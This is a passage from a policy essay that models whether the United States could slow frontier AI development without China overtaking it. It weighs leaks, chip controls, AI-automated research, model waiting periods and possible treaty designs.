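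This is a good reason to combine pacing with chip controls, as Amodei and Parrack do. RAND argues that the controls have substantially slowed China, even though officials often acted late, because the controls constrain a whole industry more than they constrain any single training run. A Chinese developer can still gather enough chips for one impressive model while the country has too few for the thousands of experiments needed to develop the next models. But if the controls also make Beijing less cooperative, as Jeffrey Ding fears, they help a unilateral slowdown more clearly than they help a treaty.

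### If AI does the research

The model also assumes steady progress, but Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how this would affect the speed of AI progress.

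Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, so that g is 24 and h is 12. The gap grows to 14 months of progress at the old speed. The United States now makes that much progress in seven months, so the lag between releases doesn't change, but the difference in what the models can do doubles. If only American research doubles in speed, the gap grows to 21 months of progress at the old speed. The United States would then give up a growing advantage by slowing down, which makes pacing harder to accept when its supporters think it is most necessary.

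Stopping also becomes more dangerous. If AI doubled China's homegrown speed to 12 and the United States stopped with a seven-month lead, China would catch up in under six months instead of ten. Chinese developers could get that boost from their own models or from American models they can still use.

In an earlier scenario, the AI Futures Project expected that a shortage of compute would keep China behind even if it stole algorithmic secrets and model weights. China trails by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up. But American companies keep racing in that scenario, so it doesn't show that they could safely stop.

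A waiting period for new models addresses self-improvement more directly than a general slowdown, because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait before using their own new models, but they usually match American models four to eight months later. That is longer than a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, so an American company that observed one would still start using its model for research before a Chinese competitor had one as good. If someone stole the weights for a Chinese competitor on the first day, the competitor would be able to use the model first, so the safety of a waiting period depends on the company's security.

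### How the case for a treaty changes

The United States needs a treaty sooner if more of China's progress is homegrown. If h is close to zero, American companies can slow down without a treaty, which would mainly protect against China building up its own research later. If h is 6, the United States can slow to about half speed without being overtaken, but it can't stop for more than ten months. If China is fully independent, it catches up 28 months after the United States slows by even a quarter. A slowdown lasting many years, which Lifland considers necessary, would probably need China's agreement unless h is very low.

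But a high h also weakens one of the US government's bargaining tools. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If the threat were to close the leaks, China would lose 12 − h months of progress a year, which is six months if half of its progress is homegrown and nothing if all of it is. The threat is therefore weakest when h is high, which is also when the United States would most need a treaty. It would then have to rely on chips or some other form of pressure.

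Whether China catches up also depends on the form of the treaty. If both countries cut their own research speed by a quarter and leaks continue, China stays seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts, which is the permanent second place that Salib expects China to reject. If they agree on a level of capability that neither may exceed, the United States waits at the limit and China catches up in about ten months. China would find that easier to accept, but the United States would give up its lead in models, though not in compute.

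Lifland's plan to pause first has a similar difficulty. A pause shows that the United States is serious, but China gains ground every month the talks go on, so it has a reason to delay. The pause puts pressure on China only if Beijing believes that American companies would start again. Salib's approach avoids this problem by putting the threat before the concession, but it might increase the hostility that makes a race dangerous.

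Opinions differ on whether China would negotiate at all. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the historian Hal Brands is optimistic about slowing down but wants Washington to seriously pursue reciprocal restraint from China. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that someone must first make China properly afraid of AI. A commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's talk of safety as a way to strengthen its market position, and Chinese officials who share that view may suspect that any American offer to slow down is a trap. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two countries still have plenty to discuss. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is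 more modest than a treaty but could build some trust.

Nobody knows h. In the model, a cautious government that slowed down a little and watched the gap would get little early warning. One year after the United States slows to 9, the gap is 5.6 months if China depends entirely on leaks, 5 if half of its progress is homegrown, and 4 if it is independent. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in a single AI model's score. After two years the gaps are 5.3, 4.1 and 1 month, which would be much easier to tell apart, but an independent China would then be only four months from catching up.

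The two countries would have little time to start negotiating then, and neither could rely on a treaty without a way to check the other's compliance. Preparing early therefore makes sense at almost any value of h. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures, which the two countries could do before either slows down.
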